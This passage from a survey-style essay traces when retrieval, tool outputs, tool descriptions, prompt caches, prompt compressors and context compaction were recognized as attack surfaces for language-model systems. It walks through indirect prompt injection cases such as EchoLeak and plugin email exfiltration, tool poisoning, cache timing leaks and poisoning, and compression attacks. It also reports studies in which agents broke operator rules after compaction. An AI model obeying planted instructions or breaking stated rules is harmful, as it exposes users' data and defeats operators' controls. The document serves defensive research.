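The results on real products were more mixed. Bing Chat could see the page open in the user's browser, and text hidden in such a page made it try to coax the user into giving a name. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, also responded to planted text, but the effect depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much weaker in larger programs. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work.

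In the Bing tests, Microsoft's product ended the conversation if a user typed a known "jailbreak", a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules. The same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. Microsoft had guarded only what users typed, evidently because it had a misbehaving user in mind.

The order of events in these months is tight enough that the dates need listing.

| Date | Event |
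| --- | --- |
| May 2022 | Preamble reports prompt injection to OpenAI |
| September 12, 2022 | Willison publishes the name |
| February 7, 2023 | Microsoft opens Bing Chat to a limited preview |
| February 23, 2023 | Greshake and colleagues post their paper |
| March 1, 2023 | Willison writes about their attack on the live Bing Chat |
| March 23, 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins and admits a small first group of users |
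| Mid-May 2023 | OpenAI opens plugins to all paying ChatGPT subscribers |

Plugins let ChatGPT browse the web and use outside services such as Expedia, Slack and Zapier. The warning about them came four weeks before their first release and nearly three months before they were in wide use. Tool outputs are therefore an exception to the claim that people ask what an attacker could do with a stage only after it is in wide use.

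Bing Chat is a less clear case. The paper came out 16 days after Microsoft began admitting people, and Greshake and colleagues wrote at the time that companies were already building models into search engines and programming tools. But they had built their mock assistant before Bing Chat or plugins came out, as one of several "potential futuristic applications", and had worked out the threat from where the designs were heading. The products that followed closely resembled the mock-up.

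### Why OpenAI went ahead

OpenAI might not have read the paper, and four weeks gave it little time to reconsider the product, but it already knew of the risk. *ChatGPT plugins*, its announcement of the product, reported that the company's own testers had found ways for plugins, if released without safeguards, to "perform sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent email and misuse information.

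OpenAI also justified going ahead by saying that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out and that many developers were already experimenting with similar ideas. Plugins would give the model information too recent, too personal or too specific to be in its training data, and links to sources would let people check its answers. OpenAI argued that a gradual release was the way to study the risks in real use. It started with a small group and said that the test results had informed this choice.

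One concrete safeguard was that OpenAI's own browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, which the company said "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. Some risk did remain, because fetching a page can itself give information away. A web address can contain data, and the site's operator sees the address requested. Greshake and colleagues had described leaks of this kind.

The announcement treated tools as a way in for attackers, but it treated retrieval mostly as a question of who may see which data. OpenAI released a retrieval plugin that searched a person's or company's own files, notes and emails and added the best matches to the conversation. The announcement stated that this plugin had no external effects and that "the main risk is data authorization and privacy". But strangers write many of the emails people receive, and a retrieved email can carry instructions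 as easily as a web page can. If a second plugin is switched on, those instructions can have external effects.

Reactions outside OpenAI varied. The newsletter What Did OpenAI Do This Week? (2023) mentioned the safeguards on March 26 but called publishers the biggest losers and warned of disinformation. Willison had already called it "a huge recipe for trouble" to have chatbots consume text from untrusted sources. In April he wrote that tools turned prompt injection from a curiosity into a dangerous vulnerability, and that he was not sure people were taking it seriously enough. He credited OpenAI with keeping its browsing and code-running features separate from the general plugin system. He was more bothered by the growing number of plugin combinations, where text arriving through one plugin triggers another.

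Such an attack appeared in public about a month later. On May 15, Willison (2023) reported the first attack on a plugin that he had seen in the wild, in the transcript of a video (*Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*). Four days later, his *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* described a proof of concept by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. One plugin fetched a web page with hidden instructions, a second retrieved the user's latest emails, and the first sent their contents to an outside address.

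OpenAI's response the same year was narrow. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had created an entry in a code repository without being asked, apparently by accident. The discussion spread, and within hours OpenAI removed the plugin responsible, because its policy required plugins to ask for confirmation. Rehberger welcomed the decision in *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, on his blog Embrace The Red, but added that other plugins remained vulnerable.

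Whether OpenAI was right to go ahead depends on what one thinks the gradual release was for. It worked as a way to learn, since it revealed the problems within weeks. But it didn't solve them before more people depended on such tools, and by David C's argument it could not have, because there was no fix to learn.

### EchoLeak

The mock email client of 2023 had a real counterpart in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that uses a worker's emails, files and chats to answer questions. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send the worker an email containing hidden instructions. If the worker later asked Copilot about something related, retrieval could add that email to the model's input alongside private material, and the instructions could make Copilot send some of that material out. The worker did not have to open the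 email or click on anything. Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

EchoLeak depended on both stages named in this section's title. Retrieval brought in a stranger's text, and the assistant's ability to load outside content let the data out. Both methods were already known. The May 2023 version of Greshake and colleagues' paper had named Microsoft 365 Copilot as a product that was starting to process messages automatically. EchoLeak received its CVE number about two years later, so knowing about this class of attack did little to keep EchoLeak out of a major product.

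Other evidence also suggests that people had not taken the warning seriously. Schneier's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* presents a study of Google's Gemini assistants in which researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. They undertook it partly because the risk was still, in their words, "frequently perceived as low". David C warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself if developers do not design their applications with prompt injection in mind. With SQL injection, the long delay came after the flaw was recognized. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and websites became safe only after a decade of break-ins had led to better defaults.

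### Tool descriptions

A tool can also add third-party text to the model's input before the tool is used. The application includes a description of each available tool in the input, and the tool's provider writes that description. OpenAI's plugins worked this way from launch, when the list of enabled plugins and the documentation for each went into the prompt. A malicious provider could put instructions in the description as well as in the tool's results.

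Early tests of agents, such as the 2024 benchmarks AgentDojo and InjecAgent, concentrated on indirect prompt injection through what tools return. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) found these too narrow and built a wider test, *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, with 10 scenarios, such as finance and online shopping, and more than 400 tools. They ran it on 13 language models and attacked the user's prompt, the hidden system prompt, the agent's memory and its tools. The most effective attack succeeded 84.30% of the time on average across the models, and the defenses they tried did little to stop the attacks.

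An attack counted toward that number if the agent used the attacker's chosen tools, and the test assumed that the attacker had already added those tools to the agent's toolkit. In some of the attacks, the attacker could also change the prompt. The number therefore doesn't measure how likely a stranger's email is to take over an office assistant. Ferrag and colleagues list a different study, with its own assumptions, in which attacks adapted to the defenses in place got through at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues' assumption about the toolkit is more useful than their number for dating when this risk was recognized. In October 2024, a month before the Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out, they wrote that attackers could get malicious tools into agents through third-party platforms.

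MCP made such tools much easier to connect. Developers previously had to write separate code for every service, but an agent using MCP can look up what a server offers and start using it. The protocol also provides for human approval of sensitive operations. Ferrag and colleagues think such plugins, connectors and protocols spread faster than the security practices around them.

On April 1, 2025, a little over four months after the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was released, the security company Invariant Labs published a warning about what it called tool poisoning. The company showed that instructions in a tool's description could make an agent hand over private files. Users typically did not see the full description that the model received, which weakens any safeguard that relies on their approval. OpenAI had announced its support for MCP only six days before the warning. If that announcement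 marks the start of wide use, the lag between wide use and recognition of tool poisoning was close to zero.

The delay looks longer if one counts from ChatGPT plugins rather than from MCP. Tool descriptions written by outsiders had been going into ChatGPT's prompts since March 2023, so the same route into the model had existed for two years. The choice of starting date can support a claim that the industry reacts slowly or that it reacts quickly. Counting from plugins seems fairer, because MCP changed how many tools an agent could reach but not how their descriptions get into the model.

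*SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports that simple poisoned descriptions lost nearly all their effect over the course of a many-step task, though the researchers were able to restore it. Earlier single-step tests had missed this decline. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing defenses were insufficient against malicious tools that users install from public platforms, and that models trained to avoid such tools often became worse at choosing legitimate ones.

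## When did caches come to be seen as a risk?

When customers share a prefix cache, one of them can sometimes use the waiting time to work out what another has sent. The cache adds nothing to the model's input and should change only the waiting time, whereas retrieved documents and tool outputs are dangerous because they put an outsider's words into the input.

### What the caches store

Before a language model writes anything, it computes a set of numbers for each token in the prompt, which it then uses to produce the answer. In the models behind chatbots, the numbers for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same first 1,000 tokens therefore need the same computation for those tokens, even if the rest differs. A prefix cache stores the results from the first prompt so that the model can reuse them for the second.

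The match has to start at the first word. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the cache holds "The quick brown fox jumps". A prompt that reads "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse four words, while "A quick brown fox jumps" can reuse none. Longer matches save more time. Sun and Xiao measured savings of 68 milliseconds for 1,024 tokens and about 300 milliseconds for 4,096 on one graphics processor running a small Llama model (*Where the Savings Go*, 2026).

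When the beginning of a text is already cached, the user gets the first token of the reply sooner. If a provider keeps one cache for all its customers, a person who sends a long text and gets an unusually fast reply can infer that someone else recently sent a text with the same beginning. How recently depends on how long the provider keeps entries, which ranges from about five minutes to 24 hours.

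A semantic cache stores finished answers and compares questions by their embedding vectors, as retrieval does. If a new question is close enough to a stored one, the system returns the stored answer without running the main model. "Recommend a comedy movie" might get the answer to an earlier request for comedy suggestions. A semantic cache can return the wrong answer, and its hits are easier to notice than prefix hits because each one saves the time needed for a whole answer.

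### Older caches had the same leak

Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker who carefully times secret-key operations may be able to find the key. The attack needed little computation and exploited how programs carried out the encryption, not a weakness in the mathematics.

In 2000, Edward Felten and Michael Schneider showed that web caches could reveal which sites a person had visited. A browser keeps copies of pages it has loaded, so a malicious website could time how long a visitor's browser took to load a page from another site and tell whether the visitor had been there before. Browsers still had this leak 15 years later. From 2005, researchers used the caches inside processors to extract encryption keys. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, published in 2018, made processors leave traces of secret data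 in their caches, and an attacker could then recover the data by timing memory accesses.

A language-model cache that strangers share belongs to the same class, so a general warning existed 24 years before the large providers sold such a cache.

### The specific warning took about a month

A 2023 paper on vLLM, open-source software for running language models, described a way to divide this stored computation into blocks that several requests can share. SGLang, a similar package whose paper appeared in 2024, stores the computation for shared prompt beginnings in a tree and reuses it automatically. DeepSeek announced prompt caching as a commercial product on August 2, 2024, followed by Anthropic on August 14 and OpenAI in October. August 2024 is a reasonable date for the start of wide use, although some providers may have cached prompts earlier without announcing it.

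In September, Song, Pang and colleagues reported in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) that both prefix and semantic caches leak. They alerted the developers of SGLang and GPTCache (an open-source semantic cache), as well as the main providers. SGLang's team told them they were one of the first two groups to report the problem, both in the same week. Gu and colleagues were already testing live services that month. At least three groups identified the problem within weeks of one another, which suggests that people who knew about cache timing could easily foresee it once the products existed.

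The lag is about one month if measured from August 2024, and more than a year if measured from the release of vLLM. Both are short compared with the four years that passed before a paper named the subword tokenizer as a target.

In tests on their own machines, Song and colleagues recovered hidden instructions one token at a time, with an average accuracy of 89% and about 111 queries per token. Gu and colleagues doubted that such an attack threatened real services yet. The tests had no network delays, relied on knowing which prompts were likely, and cleared the cache between measurements.

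The timing leak in vLLM entered the US government's vulnerability database in May 2025. The entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-46570 Detail* (2025), lists the leak as patched in version 0.9.0 and classifies it as an "observable timing discrepancy", a category that predates prompt caching. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, gives it a low severity score of 2.6 out of 10.

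The remedy in vLLM is optional. Operators can attach a "salt", an extra value, to each request, and only requests with the same salt share stored computation. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM still does not isolate users from one another by default.

### An audit of 17 providers

A provider can cache prompts without announcing it, or announce it without saying who shares the cache. In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers from the outside to find out whether they cached prompts and who shared the caches.

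The researchers compared two sets of response times. For the expected misses, an account sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent. For the expected hits, a "victim" account first sent such a prompt, and then an "attacker" account sent one that was the same for the first 95% of its length. The researchers owned both accounts. They limited replies to one token so that the time mostly reflected the work done on the prompt. By changing which two accounts they used, they could test for a cache that served one user, one organization or everybody.

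Without a cache, both sets of times should come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any time t, let F_hit(t) be the share of expected hits that came back within t, and F_miss(t) the share of expected misses. The test uses the largest gap between them:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

If, for instance, 70% of the expected hits but only 20% of the expected misses came back within 0.4 seconds, the gap D would be at least 0.5. With 250 response times in each set, the probability of a gap that large without any cache is roughly e^(−250D²), or about 10^-27. Gu and colleagues set their threshold at 10^-8, which makes a false alarm very unlikely and requires a gap of about 0.27, or slightly more after correcting for multiple tests.

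"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" found caches at eight of the 17 providers tested, and seven of those eight shared the cache among unrelated customers.

| Who shared the cache | Services |
| --- | --- |
| All customers | Llama chat models at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate; an OpenAI embedding model, at both OpenAI and Microsoft Azure |
| One organization | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
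| No cache detected | The models tested at Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI and Together |

OpenAI is among the seven because of its embedding model. Its chat model, GPT-4o mini, shared its cache only within an organization, as OpenAI's documentation stated, and Gu and colleagues did not count that as a vulnerability. A model can reuse cached work for a shared beginning only if each token depends on earlier ones alone, so the test also revealed that the embedding model has this design, which OpenAI had not published.

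The nine providers in the last row may still have had caches. DeepSeek certainly did, since its replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, but the researchers found no significant difference in its response times. It also kept each user's cache separate.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. They knew of at least five providers that made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. According to Pennas and colleagues, by 2026 OpenAI isolated its cache by organization, Anthropic by workspace, Azure by subscription, Amazon by account and Google by project.

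### How much could an attacker learn?

The audit found that several companies had exposed their customers to a leak. It could not show that anyone had exploited the leak, because the researchers targeted only their own accounts and used random letters as the secrets.

Gu and colleagues also ran their tests under conditions that favored an attacker. They used long prompts, and when they shortened either the prompt or the shared part, their ability to tell cache hits from misses fell toward chance. They also tried to extract unknown prompts but could not do it in practice, because one wrong token ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement is hard too, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache, and a fast second reply may only reflect that. An attacker could still check whether someone had recently sent a particular text, but only a text the attacker could already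 write out. The researchers thought the danger was greater for forms and templates, where only a name or number is unknown.

Even an accurate test gives unreliable positive results when most guesses are wrong. In November 2026, Sun and Xiao published a stronger method that gave false alarms less than 0.61% of the time on a server running at up to half its capacity. Suppose an attacker tries 10,000 candidate texts, of which 100 are in the cache. The other 9,900 could produce about 60 false alarms, so a positive result would be right about 62% of the time. If only ten of the 10,000 were in the cache, it would be right about 14% of the time.

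Pennas and colleagues tried to estimate how much personal information could be stolen from prompts. An automatic detector flagged such information in 19% to 27% of the prompts in three sets of conversations, and in 76% of those in a set written for training models. A language model could then guess up to 52.5% of the hidden details. These percentages probably overstate the danger, since one of the examples given of a prompt with personal information is a request to summarize an article about Barack Obama's visit to Berlin.

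No source here reports anyone stealing prompts through a cache outside a test. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since an attacker's requests look much like ordinary ones and a victim would notice nothing. Still, the low severity score seems about right for a general-purpose service. It would be too low for a service that needs to hide even the fact that somebody asked about a certain patient or company.

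### Semantic caches can serve someone else's answer

A semantic cache also leaks information through timing. With GPTCache's default settings, Song and colleagues distinguished hits from misses 81.4% of the time in one attempt and 95.4% after five. They say they were the first to report this.

The other danger is a wrong answer. A semantic cache treats two questions p and q as the same if

sim(f(p), f(q)) ≥ τ

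where f is the embedding model, sim measures how close two vectors are and τ is a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold gives more hits and more mistakes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, compare this rule with the hash functions used in security, which give a completely different output when the input changes slightly. That property makes it hard to find two inputs with the same output. A semantic cache needs the opposite property, because its purpose is to match questions that differ.

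The share of cache hits that are wrong also has a lower limit. If h is the probability that a question gets a certain stored answer, and r is the probability that this answer would be right for it, then at least 1 − r/h of those hits are wrong. For example, if an answer suits 6% of questions but the cache returns it for 10%, at least 40% of those hits are wrong, even without an attacker. The limit is only informative when h is larger than r, so a strict threshold can avoid it, though this means fewer hits.

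An attacker can plant an answer without editing the cache by asking a question that means something different from the victim's but gets a similar vector. The system stores the answer and later gives it to the victim. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack, assuming a cache shared between customers. The cache matched the victim's question to the planted answer 86% of the time. For agents that stored their choice of tool, the rate was 90.6%, and in one demonstration a financial agent placed an order that its user had not intended.

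The warning that semantic caches could be poisoned came later than the one about timing. GPTCache's developer published a paper on it in December 2023, and both Amazon and Microsoft were documenting semantic caches by 2025. Zhang and colleagues' paper on poisoning dates from January 2026, and other groups published on the subject at about the same time. If semantic caches came into wide use in 2025, this warning followed by a year at most, while the timing leak was public before wide use began. Ben-Tov and Sharif had already used a similar poisoning technique against retrieval in 2024.

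*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a stored one, a small model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and the cache returns the stored answer only if it begins similarly. The attacker controls the planted question but has much less control over how a truthful answer to the victim's question would begin. In the main tests, planted entries got through at most 4% of the time, compared with 79% to 95% without the defense.

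The check adds about 69 milliseconds per query and rejects some legitimate matches, which lowered the hit rate for harmless paraphrases from 95–100% to 85–93%. Liang and colleagues estimate that the cache keeps 73% to 97% of its savings in computation. An answer that starts correctly and turns malicious later can still pass, and one attack of this kind succeeded in 17% of attempts. LaCache does not address timing, and its developers call a defense against both problems an open question.

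### What it costs to stop the timing leak

Giving each user a separate cache stops the leak between users. Studies disagree about how much of the benefit of caching is lost. Gu and colleagues expected many of the benefits to remain, because two users rarely send long prompts that begin the same way. Pennas and colleagues cite measurements in which up to 30% of requests could reuse another user's computation. The loss must depend on the service, because all requests to one chatbot include the same long hidden instructions, while prompts that companies write themselves may have little in common.

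Pennas and colleagues built CacheSolidarity to keep most of the sharing. It records who created each stored block. When a second user reuses a block, the system allows it but flags the block, and from then on stops other users from reusing the blocks that follow. Guessing many endings to the same prompt therefore no longer works as an attack. Compared with separate caches, the system achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency.

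The system still lets the first correct guess through, and it doesn't protect the first block of a prompt. Together these gaps left 3% to 4% of the sensitive prompts in the paper's data exposed. The system also blocks some harmless sharing because it checks only who reuses a block, not what the block contains.

Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity and found more serious problems. They measured an attacker's "advantage", which is the probability of answering "cached" when a text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it is not. Guessing gives 0 and perfect knowledge gives 1. On the first reuse of another user's text, the advantage was about 0.98. The flags created a second leak, with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98, because an attacker could detect where earlier requests had left them. (They kept the protection on at all times, as the system's developers had in their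 own security tests, and first had to fix a fault in the public code.)

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) leaves the cache shared and delays replies instead. The system counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive beginning. By default, the first gets a reply at full speed, but a second soon after triggers a delay that makes cache hits take about as long as slow misses. The system delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the next few in a burst that reveals the hit.

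Three published attacks succeeded up to 92.4% of the time on undefended servers, but at most 0.4% of the time against Mirage. Ordinary public prompts took no more than 1.5% longer. A user who asked about a sensitive text while it was under suspicion waited 418 milliseconds instead of about 150. The server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches. Yan and Zhang also adapted the method to semantic caches, where it reduced three timing attacks to roughly the level of guessing. Their guarantee holds only if the system recognizes which beginnings are sensitive and the delayed hits look like real misses.

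A deeper problem with delaying replies is that a hit still frees time on the processor, so the requests waiting behind it start sooner. Sun and Xiao showed that an attacker can detect the hit from those other requests, even if the reply to the hit looks exactly like a miss. Against an idealized defense of this type, the attacker's advantage was still 0.96 to 0.99. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, which came out in the same month. But Yan and Zhang list among its strengths that the processor keeps serving other requests at full speed, which is the saving that Sun and Xiao's method detects.

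Sun and Xiao also proved that the trade-off has a limit that no delay can remove. A customer sees only what comes back from the service, such as the reply, its timing and the bill, so any benefit to the customer from other people's stored text must appear there and is also evidence that the text was stored. If the provider allows a leakage of ε, and k other accounts sent the text, a customer's benefit from it is at most on the order of k × ε. With no leakage, only the provider can benefit. The proof covers customers within ordinary rate limits and does not apply to models whose computing time depends on the content of the text.

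They therefore recommend separate caches for each group of people who trust one another. A model provider can't always identify these groups. For example, a company that runs an email assistant may serve thousands of customers through a single account with the provider, so separating caches by account would leave all those customers sharing one. Only the company can tell its customers apart, so it has to send a different salt for each of them.

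## When did compressors come to be seen as a risk?

Engineers use the word "compression" for three operations in language-model systems, and people recognized the risks of each at a different time. Prompt compression shortens a model's input by deleting words or encoding the text more densely. Context compaction replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary. Weight compression shrinks the model itself by storing its numbers less precisely (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). All three save money but lose information that nobody can recover from the result.

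### A warning from network security

Ordinary file compression, as in a zip file, loses no data. It replaces a repeated string with a short reference to the earlier copy, so text with many repeats shrinks more. Encryption hides a message's content but often not its length. If a message containing a secret is compressed before it is encrypted, and an outsider can add text to it, the encrypted message will be slightly shorter when the added text resembles the secret.

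The cryptographer John Kelsey described this leak to a mailing list in September 2001. In *Compression side channel*, Kelsey (2001) reported that when he tried to recover 16- and 32-digit PINs in experiments, the right one was among his top 20 guesses about 60% to 70% of the time. He had found no earlier work on the idea and thought most of his attacks were "basically out in academic-land". He published the formal paper, *Compression and Information Leakage of Plaintext*, in February 2002.

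In February 2003, Murdoch (2003) raised the earlier paper with the developers of GnuPG, a free encryption program, in *Possible security weaknesses incurred by compression before encryption*. He noted that people commonly thought it a good idea to compress data before encrypting it, and said he could see no obvious way to use the attack against GnuPG in general.

A year later, *Transport Layer Security Protocol Compression Methods* (Hollenbeck, 2004) added a compression method to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Hollenbeck began the security section by stating that the document does not alter the threat model of TLS, then warned in the next paragraph that anyone who can see the length of compressed data might learn something about its contents. Hollenbeck advised users of the feature to take this into account but did not explain how.

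In 2012, Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong turned the idea into a practical attack called CRIME, which recovered the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Developers responded by turning off compression in TLS. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks on Memory Compression* (2021) traces the attacks from Kelsey's work through CRIME to BREACH, a 2013 attack that used the compression of web pages, which is separate from TLS compression. Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre knew of no fix for BREACH within TLS itself when they wrote *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)* (2015). Page compression is far more common than TLS compression was, and turning it off would be expensive. According to Feisty Duck's *issues with http compression*, websites therefore left it on, and the security problems remained.

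The warning thus came before the standard, and the practical attack came eight years after the standard. For language-model caches, the older timing attacks were an early warning of the same leak. Kelsey's paper was not an early warning for prompt compressors or summarizers, because it concerns what an observer can learn from the length of losslessly compressed data, whereas the main danger with these tools is that they lose something important. The older compression case is more useful as a record of how engineers responded to a warning that seemed academic.

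### Prompts

LLMLingua, which Microsoft researchers released in 2023, shortens prompts by deleting predictable tokens. A small language model estimates how likely each token was, given the ones before it. A token with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 gives 10 bits. The compressor removes tokens with low surprise, on the theory that the main model can do without words that are easy to guess. Deleting tokens in this way is called hard compression, while soft compression turns the text into a short series of vectors that only a model can read.

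The compressor decides what the main model sees, but earlier attacks on agents had targeted the main model itself. *CompressionAttack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as the first study to define prompt compression as an attack surface in agents. It argues that compressors lack the safety training that language models receive, so small changes to a document or web page can make a harmless-looking prompt misleading once compressed.

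In the November 2025 version, their attack on hard compression succeeded on average 82% of the time in a product-recommendation test and 68% in a question-answering test. Their attack on soft compression averaged 65% and 87% on the same tests. Existing defenses detected fewer than 10% of the attacks.

The same four researchers report a broader test in *When Compression Becomes an Attack Surface* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Across three tasks and six compressors, the attack's average success rate was 71%, against 21% for the best rival method. This may be a reworked version of the first paper and is not independent confirmation, but it explains the weakness more clearly. The operator's instructions and a stranger's text share one length budget, so changes to the stranger's text can cause the compressor to discard the operator's instructions.

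No good defense has followed so far. HKUST, the group's university, advertises a student project called *Defense on the Confused Deputy Attack on context compressor of LLM Agent*, on the grounds that no practical defense can effectively block such attacks. "Confused deputy" is Hardy's term from 1988.

Liu and colleagues first posted their paper on October 27, 2025, about two years after LLMLingua's release. It was both the first to demonstrate an attack on prompt compression and the first to name that stage as a risk. The lag from wide use is harder to determine. Liu and colleagues describe prompt compression as widely adopted and point out that the popular agent frameworks LangChain, LlamaIndex and Prompt Flow include it, but they give no usage figures, and a framework can include a feature that few of its users switch on. If wide use began in 2024 or 2025, the lag was a year or so at most.

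Researchers began studying image compressors soon afterward. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (January 2026) examines models that discard some of the tokens representing an image, and describes inputs that these models get wrong only when compression is on. Security checks usually run with plenty of computing power and no compression, so they would miss such failures. By July, Wang (2026) was proposing in *Out of Sight* to use the same kind of weakness to protect web content from AI crawlers that summarize what they collect.

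### Compaction

Suppose a company tells its AI assistant never to send email to outsiders. A worker asks it to forward a contract to an outside lawyer, and the assistant refuses. The assistant keeps working until its history gets too long and the software compacts it into a summary, which covers the task but omits the rule. When the worker asks again, the assistant sends the contract.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, June 2026) opens with this example and then measures how often this happens. Chen wrote nine tasks, each with a rule early in the history, a long stretch of unrelated work, and a final request that would break the rule. Five of the rules were ordinary company policies, such as a $100 spending limit. The other four were norms that models often follow without instruction, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A program checked the assistant's last action, for instance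 by looking at the recipient's address, so the main result does not depend on anyone's judgment.

The main experiment covered seven models under seven conditions, with 189 episodes per condition and 1,323 in total. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of episodes. When Chen never gave them the rule, they did the forbidden thing 47% of the time, so a single compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

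After compaction, GLM-5.1 broke no rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash broke them 4% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.5 broke them 59% of the time. DeepSeek V4 did worse after compaction than with no rule (37%), so Chen concludes that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it. But that comparison is 16 of 27 episodes against 10 of 27, and the gap could be chance. The evidence that compaction increases violations overall is much stronger. In a larger run with five of the models, the violation rate rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

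Violations of company policies rose by 50 points on average, compared with 6 points for general norms, which models have learned in training and do not need to read in the history. Chen thinks the problem had gone unnoticed because safety tests mostly check the general norms.

#### The summarizer or the agent?

An agent with a compacted history might break a rule because compaction removed the rule, or because the agent handles long, messy histories poorly. Chen used several tests to distinguish these explanations.

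In the first, a language model judge read 405 compacted histories from five of the models, including some that Chen had tampered with. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 histories where it survived, but broke it 38% of the time in the 315 where it was missing. A panel of three judges found nearly the same split on a smaller sample, although one of the three was useless because it labeled every rule as missing.

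The second test, which used GLM-5.1, ruled out length as the cause of the violations. The model never broke a rule that was in its context, even with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary with the rule removed, it broke the rule 60% of the time. The rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Finally, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. Each cell shows how often the agent broke one of the five company policies in 15 episodes.

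| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had looked like the most obedient model, but it broke the rules 53% of the time when it worked from another model's summary. Its good record came from its own summaries, which kept the rule. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent, which is slightly too strong. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model was acting, so some agents are more cautious than others when a rule is missing. But every agent did well with GLM's summaries, and a company that tests only the acting model would miss the summarizer, which matters more.

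#### How much depends on the settings

The 30% figure comes from tight summaries. When Chen allowed 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and the violation rate was 7%. At 15 words, 23% survived and the violation rate was 28%. Chen defends the tight setting by citing advice to compact aggressively in production. A long task may involve several compactions, and after four rounds the violation rate reached 78%.

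It also matters where the rule is placed. Many frameworks leave the system message, which holds the operator's standing instructions, out of compaction, and rules placed there lost no force. Violations of the same rules rose by 50 points when the rules arrived as a user's instruction, 45 when they arrived as a stored memory and 33 when they arrived as a tool's output. A developer who controls the system message can therefore protect a rule by putting it there, but a worker who types "never email anyone outside the company" into the chat doesn't have that option.

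Some widely available software has this problem. With the summarizer from LangMem, a memory package from the company LangChain, DeepSeek V4 broke the rule in 95% of runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%, with 20 runs for each model. Microsoft's AutoGen has an option that discards the oldest messages, and DeepSeek V4 broke the rule every time with that option.

Chen also showed that someone who controls only the text an agent reads can make the agent more likely to lose a rule. This attack is related to indirect prompt injection.

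#### Pinning the rule

Chen's remedy is to copy the rules into a separate store that compaction cannot alter. After every compaction, the software puts them back into the history word for word and checks that they are there. This takes about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of the history at the length where real systems compact it. In the main experiment, it reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It also did not make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions when the rules were restored this way, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history.

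Pinning protects only rules that somebody has recognized and quoted, so it can't protect an unwritten understanding. Even with pinning, a message that falsely claimed to come from the operator raised violations to 17%, or 10% after Chen strengthened the pin. This happens because genuine and forged policy changes both reach the model as text, the same reason David C gave for prompt injection in general. Chen believes that only a separate, trusted channel for the operator could solve this.

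Others reached similar conclusions at about the same time. Chen credits Santos-Grueiro, who in May 2026 described policies going missing as software assembles an agent's context and independently proposed pinning them. In April, Gamage found that prohibitions weaken as conversations get longer, but attributed this to the model's attention, not to deletion. Compaction has no clear launch date, but software for it was available by 2024. A 2025 paper that Chen cites already describes it as routine, with some users triggering it at as few as 5,000 tokens. Counting from 2025, it took about a year for compaction to be recognized as a risk.

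Chen's long reference list omits *CompressionAttack*, which appeared eight months earlier and also dealt with information lost when software shortens an agent's input. Similarly, several groups working on tokenizers each believed they were first.

### Keeping the meaning and losing the refusal

Chen's rules disappeared from the text. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, found that a soft compressor, which turns text into vectors, can preserve a request's meaning and still change how the model responds. They added a compressor to each of four small instruction-tuned models and compared how often the models refused harmful requests.

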